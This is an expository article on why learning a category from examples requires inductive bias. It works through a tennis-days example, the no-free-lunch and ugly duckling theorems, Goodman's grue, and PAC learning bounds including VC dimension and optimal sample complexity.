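# Generalisation from Few Examples: Why Learning a Category Takes Many Examples and How Inductive Bias Reduces the Number

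## What it means to learn a category from examples

Learning a category from examples means working out a general rule from particular cases. A child hears adults call some animals "dog" and others something else, and soon applies the word to dogs she has never met. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and then sorts new ones. Machine learning researchers usually call this task concept learning. The examples never cover all the cases, and many rules fit them, so the learner has to go beyond its evidence. How many examples it needs depends heavily on what it assumes before it sees any.

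### Days for tennis

Suppose someone wants to learn which days are good for tennis. Four attributes describe a day: the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), the temperature (warm or cold), the humidity (normal or high) and the wind (weak or strong). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses a slightly larger version of this problem, about the days on which a man enjoys his favourite water sport, and introduces most of the standard vocabulary.

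An *instance* is one thing to classify, in this case a day. A *category*, or concept, is a rule that puts every possible instance either in or out. The learner does not know the category "good for tennis" and sees only some labelled examples of it:

| Day | Sky | Temperature | Humidity | Wind | Good for tennis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Weak | Yes |
| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Yes |
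| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | No |

A *hypothesis* is a rule that the learner could adopt, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all such rules. If this learner considers only rules that fix the values of some attributes and ignore the others, such as "sunny, with weak wind", its hypothesis class contains 109 rules, including one that rejects every day. There are millions of ways to divide 24 days into good and bad, so the class covers only a tiny fraction of them.

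Three examples eliminate all but three of the 109 permitted rules. The two good days differed in humidity and wind, so a permitted rule that accepts both days cannot depend on either. The bad day eliminates the rule that accepts everything. The remaining rules are "sunny and warm", "sunny" and "warm". They make up the *version space*, the set of hypotheses that agree with every example so far.

*Generalisation* means classifying correctly instances that were not among the examples, and the learner can already do this for some days. All three surviving rules classify a sunny, warm day with normal humidity and strong wind as good, although no such day is in the table, and a cold, cloudy day as bad. The rules give the same answer for 9 of the 21 unseen days and different answers for the other 12. A warm, cloudy day would be useful to ask about next. It is good under "warm" and bad under the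 other two rules, so an answer of "good" would leave only "warm".

Even the agreement on nine days depends on the restriction to simple rules. "Sunny or warm" also fits the table. So do "every day except day 3", which accepts the cold, cloudy day, and "days 1 and 2 and no others", which rejects nearly every day. The learner never considered these rules, though nothing in the examples excludes them.

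### Inductive bias

In 1980 Mitchell named this extra ingredient *bias*. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his definition, which covers "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" except the requirement that a rule must fit every example. The full term is now *inductive bias*.

Mitchell's chapter makes the idea exact. Take the training examples D, a new instance x, and the label that the learner gives to x. That label does not normally follow by logic from D and x alone. The learner's inductive bias is a minimal set of further assumptions B that would make it follow, for every x and every category the learner might face:

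B, D and x together entail the learner's label for x.

Under this definition, learners can be ranked by how much they assume. A learner that only stores the tennis table and looks days up in it assumes nothing, and can label 3 of the 24 days. A second learner labels a day only when all the surviving rules agree on it. It labels 12 days, and its B is the single assumption that the true category lies in its hypothesis class. A third learner adopts the most specific surviving rule, "sunny and warm", and treats all other days as bad. It labels all 24 days, but gets eight of them wrong if the true rule is "warm".

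Gordon and desJardins therefore distinguish the strength of a bias from its correctness. A bias is strong if it leaves a small hypothesis class, and correct if that class contains the true category. In their example, a learner must work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that attends to size and colour will conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that attends to shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the two examples. When a small blue sphere comes along, only the learner that attended to shape classifies it correctly, and the first two examples gave no reason to choose shape over size and colour. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) states more generally that whether an inductive bias helps or hurts depends on the truth about what is being learned.

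As Baxter (2011) writes in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, the designer must choose a hypothesis class that is large enough to contain a solution but small enough to allow reliable generalisation from a training set of reasonable size. One of several measures of a class's size is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of instances that the class can label in every possible way. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) instead measures how much information it takes to single out, from a broad space of models, those that generalise well.

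### Hard bias, soft bias and priors

A *hard bias* rules out some hypotheses, while a *soft bias* only ranks them. The restriction to 109 tennis rules is a hard bias, and it can rule out the correct rule. Suppose days are good when the sky is sunny or cloudy, and the learner sees three days that differ only in the sky: sunny (good), cloudy (good) and rainy (bad). Any permitted rule that accepts the first two days has to ignore the sky, so it also accepts the rainy day, and the version space is empty. A learner with a soft preference for the same simple rules would have fallen back on "sunny or cloudy". Many practical programs use a soft bias. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* gives the example of decision-tree programs, which classify by a series of branching questions and try small trees before large ones.

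A *prior* is a soft bias in numbers: a probability for each hypothesis before any example comes in. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the examples D:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(D | h) is the probability of the examples if h is true, and P(D) is the same for every h and makes the results add up to one. If someone picks the days without regard to the rule and labels them without error, any hypothesis that conflicts with an example drops to zero, and the rest keep their prior proportions. If the three surviving tennis rules have equal priors, a warm, cloudy day has a one-in-three chance of being good. If the learner instead started out thinking "warm" was three times as probable as either of the others, the chance is three in five, so the same three examples change the verdict from probably bad to probably good. A hard bias is the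 extreme case, a prior of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that restricting the hypothesis class, long the textbook advice, is unnecessary and often harmful. His running example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted with a larger penalty on the higher-order terms than on the lower ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, because that fits the data with the smallest penalty. If they do not, the higher-order terms let the curve bend to fit them. In his tests, such a polynomial did as well as a low-order one on small data sets and could still follow complicated data when there was more of it.

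In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) find the same pattern in large language models, whose biases they see as more like soft priors than a fixed list of possible grammars. Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has a hard limit, since none can consider an uncomputable hypothesis. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but call it trivial. They seem right, because a limit that all learners share cannot explain why one needs fewer examples than another.

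### Two other things called "bias"

In ordinary speech and much writing about AI, "bias" means prejudice. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) observes that in fairness research the word has become a synonym for all kinds of unjust machine behaviour. An inductive bias need not concern people at all. A learner's preference for "warm" over "sunny", for example, is not unfair to anyone. The two kinds of bias can still be connected. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) surveyed the word's many meanings and concluded that bias in the process of building a model may or may not contribute to social discrimination by the finished model, and that the influence is sometimes good.

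Statisticians use the word "bias" for a systematic error. Dietterich and Kong explain that it can be found by training the same algorithm on many training sets of equal size, averaging its predictions for a given point, and subtracting the true value. For example, straight lines fitted to a sine wave will miss the bumps whatever the sample. Variance is a separate quantity that measures how much the individual predictions scatter around their average.

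An inductive bias is something a learner has before the data arrive, while statistical bias is an error that one can measure only against the truth. Dietterich and Kong measured how the first affects the second. On an artificial problem with six categories and slanted boundaries, the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest example and assumes little else, made 2,074 errors on average, 377 from statistical bias and the rest from variance. Decision trees that had to keep at least 25 training examples in every final branch made 4,476 errors, 4,281 of them from statistical bias. The trees' inductive bias was strong and wrong for the problem. On a different problem, whose boundaries a decision tree could match exactly, the trees averaged 17 errors, none from statistical bias. Dietterich and Kong attributed this to an inductive bias that suited the problem and was only moderately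 strong. By their account, even a suitable inductive bias leads to high statistical bias if it is too strong.

### Three numbers behind "few examples"

People who say that a learner needs few examples may be counting quite different things.

The *from-scratch number* is how many examples a learner needs when it starts with only its built-in bias. The mathematical theory of learning mostly studies this number. The theory's central quantity is *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence.

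The *new-category number* is how many labelled examples of one new category an experienced learner needs. Researchers call it *few-shot learning* when this number is a handful. A machine can get its experience from *pretraining*, which is training on a large general body of data before the task of interest, or from *meta-learning*, which is training on many tasks so that new ones of the same kind need fewer examples. Through *in-context learning*, language models can also pick up a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

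The *whole-history number* counts all the data the learner has ever taken in, labelled or unlabelled, on any subject.

A newcomer to a tennis club who hears the members' verdicts on three of the 24 days may guess the rest quite well. Her new-category number is three, but her whole-history number also includes decades of weather. A program with random initial weights may need most of the 24 days, say twenty. We can't tell much about which of them learns better by comparing her three with the program's twenty, because three is a new-category number and twenty is a from-scratch number. Claims about *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, are incomplete until we know which number they refer to.

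Much of the argument about AI and human learning comes from switching between these counts. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential* that it is a puzzle that language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) when no human sees trillions of words. That comparison is about whole histories. He went on to say that trained models are very good at learning from what is in their input, which is about new categories and new tasks. Patel takes the other side in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He writes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience are counted. He also complains that pretrained models need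 huge amounts of expert material for each further skill. He and Amodei could both be right, because Amodei was talking about examples in a model's input and Patel about examples that companies use for further training.

It is also unclear where to start counting a learner's experience. Humans are born with powerful inductive biases, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) attributes language models' need for so much data to their lack of equally good ones. Amodei suggests that pretraining falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, since models begin as random weights and brains do not. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an attempt to supply the missing biases by training a model only on synthetic sequences, each from a newly invented "language". The model could then infer the patterns of natural language from text in its input. It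 had no experience of natural language from training, but considerable experience if the synthetic sequences count. The data also differ in kind, since web text is unlike the speech children hear, and children also see, touch and get answers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) therefore treats every comparison of human and machine token counts as a rough illustration.

### What proofs, experiments and comparisons can establish

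A proof holds for every learner that meets its assumptions. It can show what is impossible without a bias, or how many examples are enough with one, but not whether the assumptions fit a child or a language model, or whether a particular bias suits the world. Gordon and desJardins value theoretical analysis of biases as long as it does not simplify too much, and they recommend trying biases out where little is known in advance.

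Controlled experiments can identify causes because the experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. When the learner is a machine, the experimenter can control its entire history, but an adult arrives at the laboratory with an evolved brain and a lifetime of learning. An experiment may therefore show which bias she has without showing where it came from.

Uncontrolled comparisons, such as that between a child and a commercial language model, involve the learners people care about and can establish roughly how much more data one uses than the other. But the two also differ in built-in structure, kind of data, size and what they are learning to do, so the gap in data alone is not enough to determine which of these differences is responsible.

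## Proof by counting: without a bias, a learner can only memorise

The learner in the tennis example considered 109 rules and ignored millions of others. We can prove by counting that if it had considered every possible category and used only the examples to choose among them, it could have done no better than guess about any day it had not seen.

### How many categories there are

A tennis rule has four options for the sky (sunny, cloudy, rainy or any) and three for each of the other three attributes, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules. Adding the rule that rejects every day makes 109. With no restriction, each of the 24 days can be good or bad, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible categories. The 109 rules cover about one in 154,000 of them.

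The gap widens very quickly with more attributes. An instance with forty two-valued attributes takes only five bytes to describe, far less than a small photograph. Yet there are 2^40 such instances, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) possible categories, a number with about 331 billion digits. The number of "this value or any value" rules also grows, but only to 3^40 + 1, which has 20 digits. A learner restricted to these rules can still learn from few examples, because the number of examples it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules.

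### Mitchell's argument

In the 1980 paper that introduced the term "bias" in this sense, Mitchell considered a learner whose hypothesis class contains every subset of the instances. Suppose this learner has seen some correctly labelled examples and is then given an instance x that was not among them.

If we take any category in this learner's version space and switch only whether it accepts x, the result is still a category, because every subset counts as one. It still agrees with the examples, because x is not among them, so it is also in the version space. Switching again restores the original category, so the version space divides into pairs that differ only on x. Therefore, exactly half of the categories in the version space accept x and half reject it.

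The three days in the tennis table leave 2^21 = 2,097,152 categories. Under every simple rule that survived, a sunny, warm day with normal humidity and strong wind is good. But of all the surviving categories, half (1,048,576) include that day and half exclude it, and the same is true of each of the other 20 unseen days. Even after 23 days, two categories remain, and only one of them includes the 24th day. If the learner takes a vote among the surviving categories, it gets a tie on every unseen day. If it adopts the most specific category that fits, it accepts only the good days it has already seen, so it too has only a lookup table.

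Mitchell also pointed out how little a restricted class of rules can express. Five features with two values each give 2^5 = 32 instances and therefore 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 subsets. If a rule must either require one value or accept any value for each feature, there are only 3^5 = 243 rules. He estimated that these rules can express about one in ten million of the subsets. The actual share is about one in 17.7 million, so his estimate has the right order of magnitude but is a little high.

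### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same argument works for any number of labels. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version for finite sets. Suppose there are n instances and k possible labels, and the learner knows the correct labels of m instances, where m is less than n. Then:

- exactly k^(n−m) ways of labelling all the instances agree with the examples;
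- for any unseen instance x and any label y, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these labellings give x the label y.

A complete labelling chooses one of k labels separately for each instance. The examples fix m of these choices and leave n − m open, so k^(n−m) labellings fit the examples. Fixing the label of x as y leaves n − m − 1 choices open, whichever label y is.

Each of the k possible labels for x therefore appears in 1/k of the labellings that fit the examples. If a learner starts with an equal prior for every labelling and applies Bayes' rule, it gives each label of x a probability of 1/k, the same as before it saw the examples. Testing on extra data does not solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who draws labellings at random from those that fit the examples, checks each one against a held-out set, and stops when one passes. That labelling is correct on the examples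 and the held-out set, but its labels for all other instances are still random.

In their worked example, the numbers from 0 to 18 serve as both instances and labels. The learner sees that 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8 and 11 has the label 11. What is the label of 0? About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit the three points, and each of the 19 possible answers has about 15 quintillion (19^15) of them behind it. Most people would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But consider this rule, in arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18:

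f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at each of the three observed points, so this rule fits them just as well. It gives 0 the label 9.

Class size gives no reason to prefer f(x) = x to its rival, even though small classes are supposed to be safer. The rule f(x) = x belongs to the straight lines, a class with 19 × 19 = 361 members, while the rival belongs to the 130,321 polynomials with terms up to x³. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival also belongs to a class of 361, the polynomials that begin x³ − 4x² and differ only in their last two terms. If the truth is f(x) = x, the straight lines do well and this other class does badly, and if the truth is the rival rule, the results are reversed. The other class looks like cheating because hardly anyone would have chosen it before seeing the data. This complaint is reasonable, but it rests on a prior preference,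 which the counting does not supply. Whether simplicity can justify the preference is a separate question.

### Every win has a matching loss

"No free lunch" is the name for a family of results from the 1990s, and Wolpert credits it to the computer scientist David Haussler. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) found that no learning algorithm has an overall advantage over another when all targets count equally. He measured off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on instances outside the examples, so a learner gets no credit for memorising.

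Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Three mornings have eight possible histories. A prediction method needs one guess for each of the seven records it might face, so there are 128 possible methods. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. A method that expects yesterday's result to continue therefore makes the same total number of errors across the eight histories as one that expects the opposite.

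The tennis learners are in the same position. Whatever labels a learner gives the 21 days outside the table, at least 16 of them are right in 27,896 of the surviving categories, about 1.3 per cent, and at least 16 are wrong in another 27,896. This holds both for a learner that adopts "sunny and warm" and for one that calls every day good.

Wolpert's best-known application of the theorem is to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. The user trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most errors. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes two scientists who choose among the same favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist is in effect a rule that turns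 data into predictions, so the theorem covers both. The scientist who uses anti-cross-validation wins as often as the other, once each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert admits that targets on which she wins are hard to construct, and that he can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer her method. He concludes that trust in cross-validation reflects a prior that nobody disputes, although it is very difficult to express mathematically.

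### Green and grue

These theorems resemble the philosopher David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the no-free-lunch theorem a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a puzzle closer to category learning, which is that even someone who is sure the future will resemble the past still has to decide in which respects.

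Goodman invented the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that unexamined emeralds are blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to drawing a curve through a finite number of points, since many curves pass through all of them. The strange polynomial that agrees with f(x) = x at 4, 8 and 11 is one such curve.

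Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which colour words are basic, so "grue" can't be disqualified on that ground. Suppose a people's basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that one may extend to new cases, which Goodman called projectible, and predicates that one may not. In machine learning terms, that distinction is an inductive bias.

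### The ugly duckling theorem

A learner can use similarity instead of choosing among rules, giving each new instance the label of the example it most resembles. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this needs a bias too. According to his ugly duckling theorem, if similarity is the number of properties two things share, and every possible property counts, then an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

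In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson counts the properties that two things share. If there are n complete descriptions that a thing might satisfy, and a property is any set of these descriptions, there are 2^n properties. Two things with different descriptions share every property that includes both descriptions. Each of the other n − 2 descriptions may be in or out of the set, so any two such things share 2^(n−2) properties. By the same reasoning, each has 2^(n−2) properties that the other lacks. The shared properties are therefore always one third of those that at least one of the two has.

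Days 1 and 2 in the tennis table are both sunny and warm, while days 1 and 3 differ in all four attributes. Yet each pair appears together in the same number of categories, 2^22 = 4,194,304. The counts differ only if we restrict the categories. Of the 109 simple rules, four accept both day 1 and day 2, but only the rule that accepts everything accepts both day 1 and day 3. Days 1 and 2 seem more alike because we treat sky, temperature, humidity and wind as the properties that matter.

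Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, presents the ugly duckling and the grue emerald as cases of a single general theorem. Blumson regards the conclusion about similarity as absurd and looks for the premise to reject. A strict ban on artificial "either-or" properties would not help, because even "warm" is equivalent to "warm and windy or warm and still". The ban would leave only complete descriptions, which no two different things share, so everything would again be equally similar to everything else, this time to degree zero. Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. The weights restore ordinary judgements of similarity, but somebody has to supply them.

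### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

If all possible sequences of tasks count equally, a learner cannot get its bias from earlier tasks either, for the same reason. People usually bring experience of earlier categories to a new one. A club secretary who knows which days nine members like would expect the tenth to have similar tastes, but that expectation is justified only if some sequences of tastes are more likely than others.

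Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by applying their theorem a second time. Suppose there are N tasks, each of which is to learn a function that assigns one of k labels to each of n instances. There are k^n such functions. If we number them, we can treat the whole series of tasks as one large function that assigns to each task the number of its correct answer. The learner has seen the value of this large function for the m tasks it has completed and must predict the value for the next. By the original theorem, every possible value leaves the same number of ways to fill in the remaining tasks, k^((N−m−1)n). Even if all nine members like exactly the sunny, warm days, each of the 16,777,216 categories is still equally possible for the tenth.

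The same paper argues from a toy model that evolution also needs an initial bias, although natural selection apparently started without any knowledge and produced animals that learn well. In the model, an infinite population of creatures is born with fixed responses to the numbers 0 to 18, and each day a creature survives only if it answers that day's number with the same number. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors answer those three correctly. If the original population contained every possible function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new input correctly on the fourth day, which is the chance rate. Selection has worked exactly like Bayes' rule with an equal prior. The survivors would do better if f(x) = x had been common in the original population, but that would be an initial bias.

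Wolpert raises the same difficulty for a practical proposal to record how well various algorithms did on past problems and train a model to predict which will do best on the next. The model is itself a learner, so its predictions also depend on the assumption that new problems resemble old ones, and that assumption needs its own justification. Learning from earlier tasks still works in practice when the tasks have something in common, but the past tasks alone cannot prove that the next one will share it.

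### What the theorems assume

The counts are beyond dispute, but a claim about how well learners perform also requires the assumption that all target categories have equal weight. For tennis, this means giving each of the 16,777,216 categories the same probability, which is the same as labelling each of the 24 days by tossing a fair coin. The label of one day then carries no information about the label of any other, so no method could learn anything from examples beyond the labels of those examples.

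In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's law but argued that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. If some categories are more probable than others, a learner's expected performance can be better than chance. Gains on some categories cancel losses on others only under special symmetries that nobody has reason to assume in advance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly describe giving every category equal weight as an assumption that learning is impossible, and ask Wolpert to justify it.

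Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that he never claimed the real distribution was uniform, and that the uniform average is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms. He adds that knowing only that the real distribution is uneven does not help a learner. If people's tastes in weather followed some strange alternating pattern, the distribution would be uneven too, but a preference for simple rules would do badly. He also averages over all possible distributions and finds that an algorithm which beats another on some of them must lose correspondingly on the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this leaves the same problem, because treating all distributions equally also needs a justification. They are right that equal counts are not evidence about how often a learner will meet each kind of category, but any argument for a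 particular learner must still include a claim about the world, as Wolpert says.

Part of the conclusion holds without any averaging. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results for learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. If success means making no more mistakes after some point, the sequence must match the learner's predictions from then on, so its finite opening determines the rest. There are only as many finite openings as there are whole numbers, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences, so every learner fails on far more sequences than it masters. This result concerns how many sequences exist and does not show which ones nature produces.

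The theorems are therefore compatible with induction working in the actual world, and with some learning algorithms being better than others in practice. They also leave room for some guarantees that need no assumptions about the world. Wolpert notes that the theorems compare algorithms one at a time, and that a method which switches between several predictors according to their past success can be guaranteed not to fall far behind the best of them. This guarantee is relative to the predictors used, so if they are all poor, the combined method may be poor too.

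Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest viewing many standard learning algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user chooses for the problem. We can then ask how well an algorithm does relative to that class, without first proving that the class suits the world. In this relative sense, cross-validation does have a better justification than its opposite, and we can calculate how many examples a given class requires.

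## How many examples a learner with a bias needs

A learner with a restricted hypothesis class can generalise, and the size of the class largely determines how many examples the learner needs. Haussler (1986) showed in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that one can measure a bias in a way that relates directly to how well the learner performs.

### Probably approximately correct learning

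Random examples can never guarantee a perfect rule, because a batch may repeat the same few instances or miss a rare one. The standard theory therefore uses two tolerances. The *error* of a rule is the probability that it misclassifies a new random instance, and ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable error. The second tolerance, δ (delta), is the largest acceptable probability of drawing a batch so unrepresentative that the learner produces a rule with error above ε. A learner that meets both tolerances is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of batches lead to a rule that correctly classifies at least nine in ten new instances.

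The theory assumes that the examples and later cases all come independently from the same fixed probability distribution, which the learner does not have to know. In the basic version, the labels contain no mistakes and the true category belongs to the hypothesis class. The sample complexity is then the smallest number of examples with which some learner can meet ε and δ for every distribution and every category in the class.

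Most accounts trace PAC learning to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that his model differed from the modern one. His learner received only positive examples, could ask whether instances it chose belonged to the category, and had to avoid accepting anything outside it. The modern version uses positive and negative examples and counts wrongly accepting an instance the same as wrongly rejecting one.

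### Counting the rules that could mislead

For a finite hypothesis class, a short argument gives a number of examples that is always enough. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, presents the argument for any learner that adopts a rule from its version space, no matter which one. H is the hypothesis class, |H| the number of rules in it, and m the number of examples.

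1. Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A random example agrees with a given bad rule with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. All m examples agree with that rule with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
4. This probability is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

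The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a large class can still be easy to learn. At ε = 0.1, doubling the number of rules adds only about seven examples.

For instances with forty two-valued attributes, there are about 12 quintillion "this value or any value" rules, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 43.9. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 470 examples are enough. Doubling the number of attributes would raise this to 909, and making δ fifty times smaller would raise it only to 509. Higher accuracy requires many more examples, about 4,700 for an ε of 0.01.

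A learner that considers every possible category has 2^(2^40) of them to choose from. The logarithm of this number is about 762 billion, so the formula gives 7.6 trillion examples, nearly seven times the number of distinct instances. A lookup table would need fewer. It is wrong on about half of the instances it has not seen, so its error falls to 0.1 once it has seen 80 per cent of all instances. If all instances are equally likely, this takes about 1.8 trillion random examples, because some instances are drawn more than once. The formula overestimates the number needed here, but it correctly implies that a learner without a bias has to see most of the instances.

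The formula is also pessimistic for small problems. The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* apply it to Mitchell's water-sport problem, which has 973 rules, and get 98.8 examples for the same ε and δ, even though the problem has only 96 different days. Much of the overestimate comes from step 3, which adds up the bad rules' chances of survival as if no two ever survived together. Two rules that differ only on a few rare instances nearly always survive or fail together, so counting them separately overstates the chance that a bad rule survives.

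### VC dimension

Counting the possible rules doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Suppose a tennis player likes temperatures within some range, and the learner has to find its two ends. The possible ranges form an infinite class, yet such a range isn't hard to learn. The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in the early 1970s, works for such classes too, because it isn't based on the number of rules.

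A class *shatters* a set of instances if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class, usually written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Temperature ranges shatter the pair 10 and 20 degrees, because a range can contain both temperatures, only the lower, only the higher, or neither. They cannot shatter 10, 20 and 30 degrees, because any range that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The same is true of any other three temperatures, so the VC dimension of temperature ranges is 2.

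The VC dimension of the 109 tennis rules is 4. The rules can shatter four days that each differ in one respect from a sunny, warm day with normal humidity and weak wind. One is cloudy, one cold, one humid and one windy. A rule can reject any selection of these days and accept the rest by requiring the original day's value for each attribute on which a rejected day differs. "Sunny, with weak wind" rejects the cloudy day and the windy day and accepts the other two. The rules cannot shatter any set of five days. To reject only one of the five, a rule must fix an attribute on which the other four share a value and that day differs. Each of the five would need its own attribute, and there are only four. By the same reasoning, the VC dimension of the forty-attribute rules is 40. The class of all categories shatters the entire set of instances, so its VC dimension is 1.1 trillion.

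Shattering d instances takes at least 2^d different rules, so the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most the base-2 logarithm of |H|. A class is PAC learnable from a finite number of examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The general formulas are useful for infinite classes, where the rules can't be counted, but for finite classes they can be looser than simple counting. For the forty-attribute rules, the formula in *Computational Learning Theory* gives about 22,700 examples, while counting the rules gives 470.

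### Why every learner needs at least this order of examples

All of these figures are numbers of examples that suffice. There is also a limit on how far a better learner could reduce them, because in the worst case every learner needs at least some fixed fraction of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

The part with d comes from a set that the class shatters. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, give the argument in terms of information. For example, let ε be 0.01, and suppose the class shatters a set of 101 instances. One of them turns up 96 per cent of the time, and the other 100 share the remaining 4 per cent equally. A learner that mislabels more than 25 of the rare instances has an error above 0.01. Every combination of labels is possible, so the learner can only guess the labels of instances it hasn't seen, and it will get about half of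 them wrong. It therefore has to see about 50 of the rare instances. Only one example in 25 shows a rare instance, and some will be repeats, so this takes about 1,700 examples. In general, the learner has to find out a number of labels proportional to d, and the share of examples that reveal one is proportional to ε. Arunachalam and de Wolf prove that even examples given as quantum states would reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor.

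The part with δ can be derived from just two rules that agree on every instance except one, which has probability slightly above ε. Until that instance appears, the learner cannot tell which rule is true. The learner needs roughly ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or about 300 at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, to reduce the chance of missing that instance to δ.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) lists the known lower bounds with their constants. One of them shows that any learner needs at least 27 examples to meet ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 on the forty-attribute rules. The number needed in the worst case is therefore between 27 and 470.

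### Closing the gap

For decades, the best general upper bounds on the number of examples exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. On the order of (d × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for any learner that picks a rule consistent with them. The extra factor of ln(1/ε) is only about 4.6 at an error of 0.01, but nobody knew whether learning required it or better proofs could remove it.

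Whether the factor can be removed depends on what the learner may output. Hanneke removed it with a learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. He built on a proof by Hans Simon, which works roughly as follows. Suppose one classifier makes errors in some region. If instances from that region are at all common, a second classifier's separate training data will include correctly labelled examples from it, so the second classifier will rarely make errors there. The two classifiers therefore seldom fail on the same instance, and the vote fails only where many classifiers do.

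A vote among rules in the class can produce a rule outside it. If "sunny", "warm" and "weak wind" vote, the result accepts any day with at least two of these features, and none of the 109 tennis rules does that. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) explains that for some classes, a learner that has to output a rule from the class cannot avoid the logarithmic factor. The paper also compares how many voters the voting methods need. With 10,000 examples, Hanneke's method needs about 1,500. A 2023 result by Kasper Green Larsen achieves the same guarantee with about 230 voters through bagging, which trains each voter on a random resample of the data. A still more recent proof uses only three voters.

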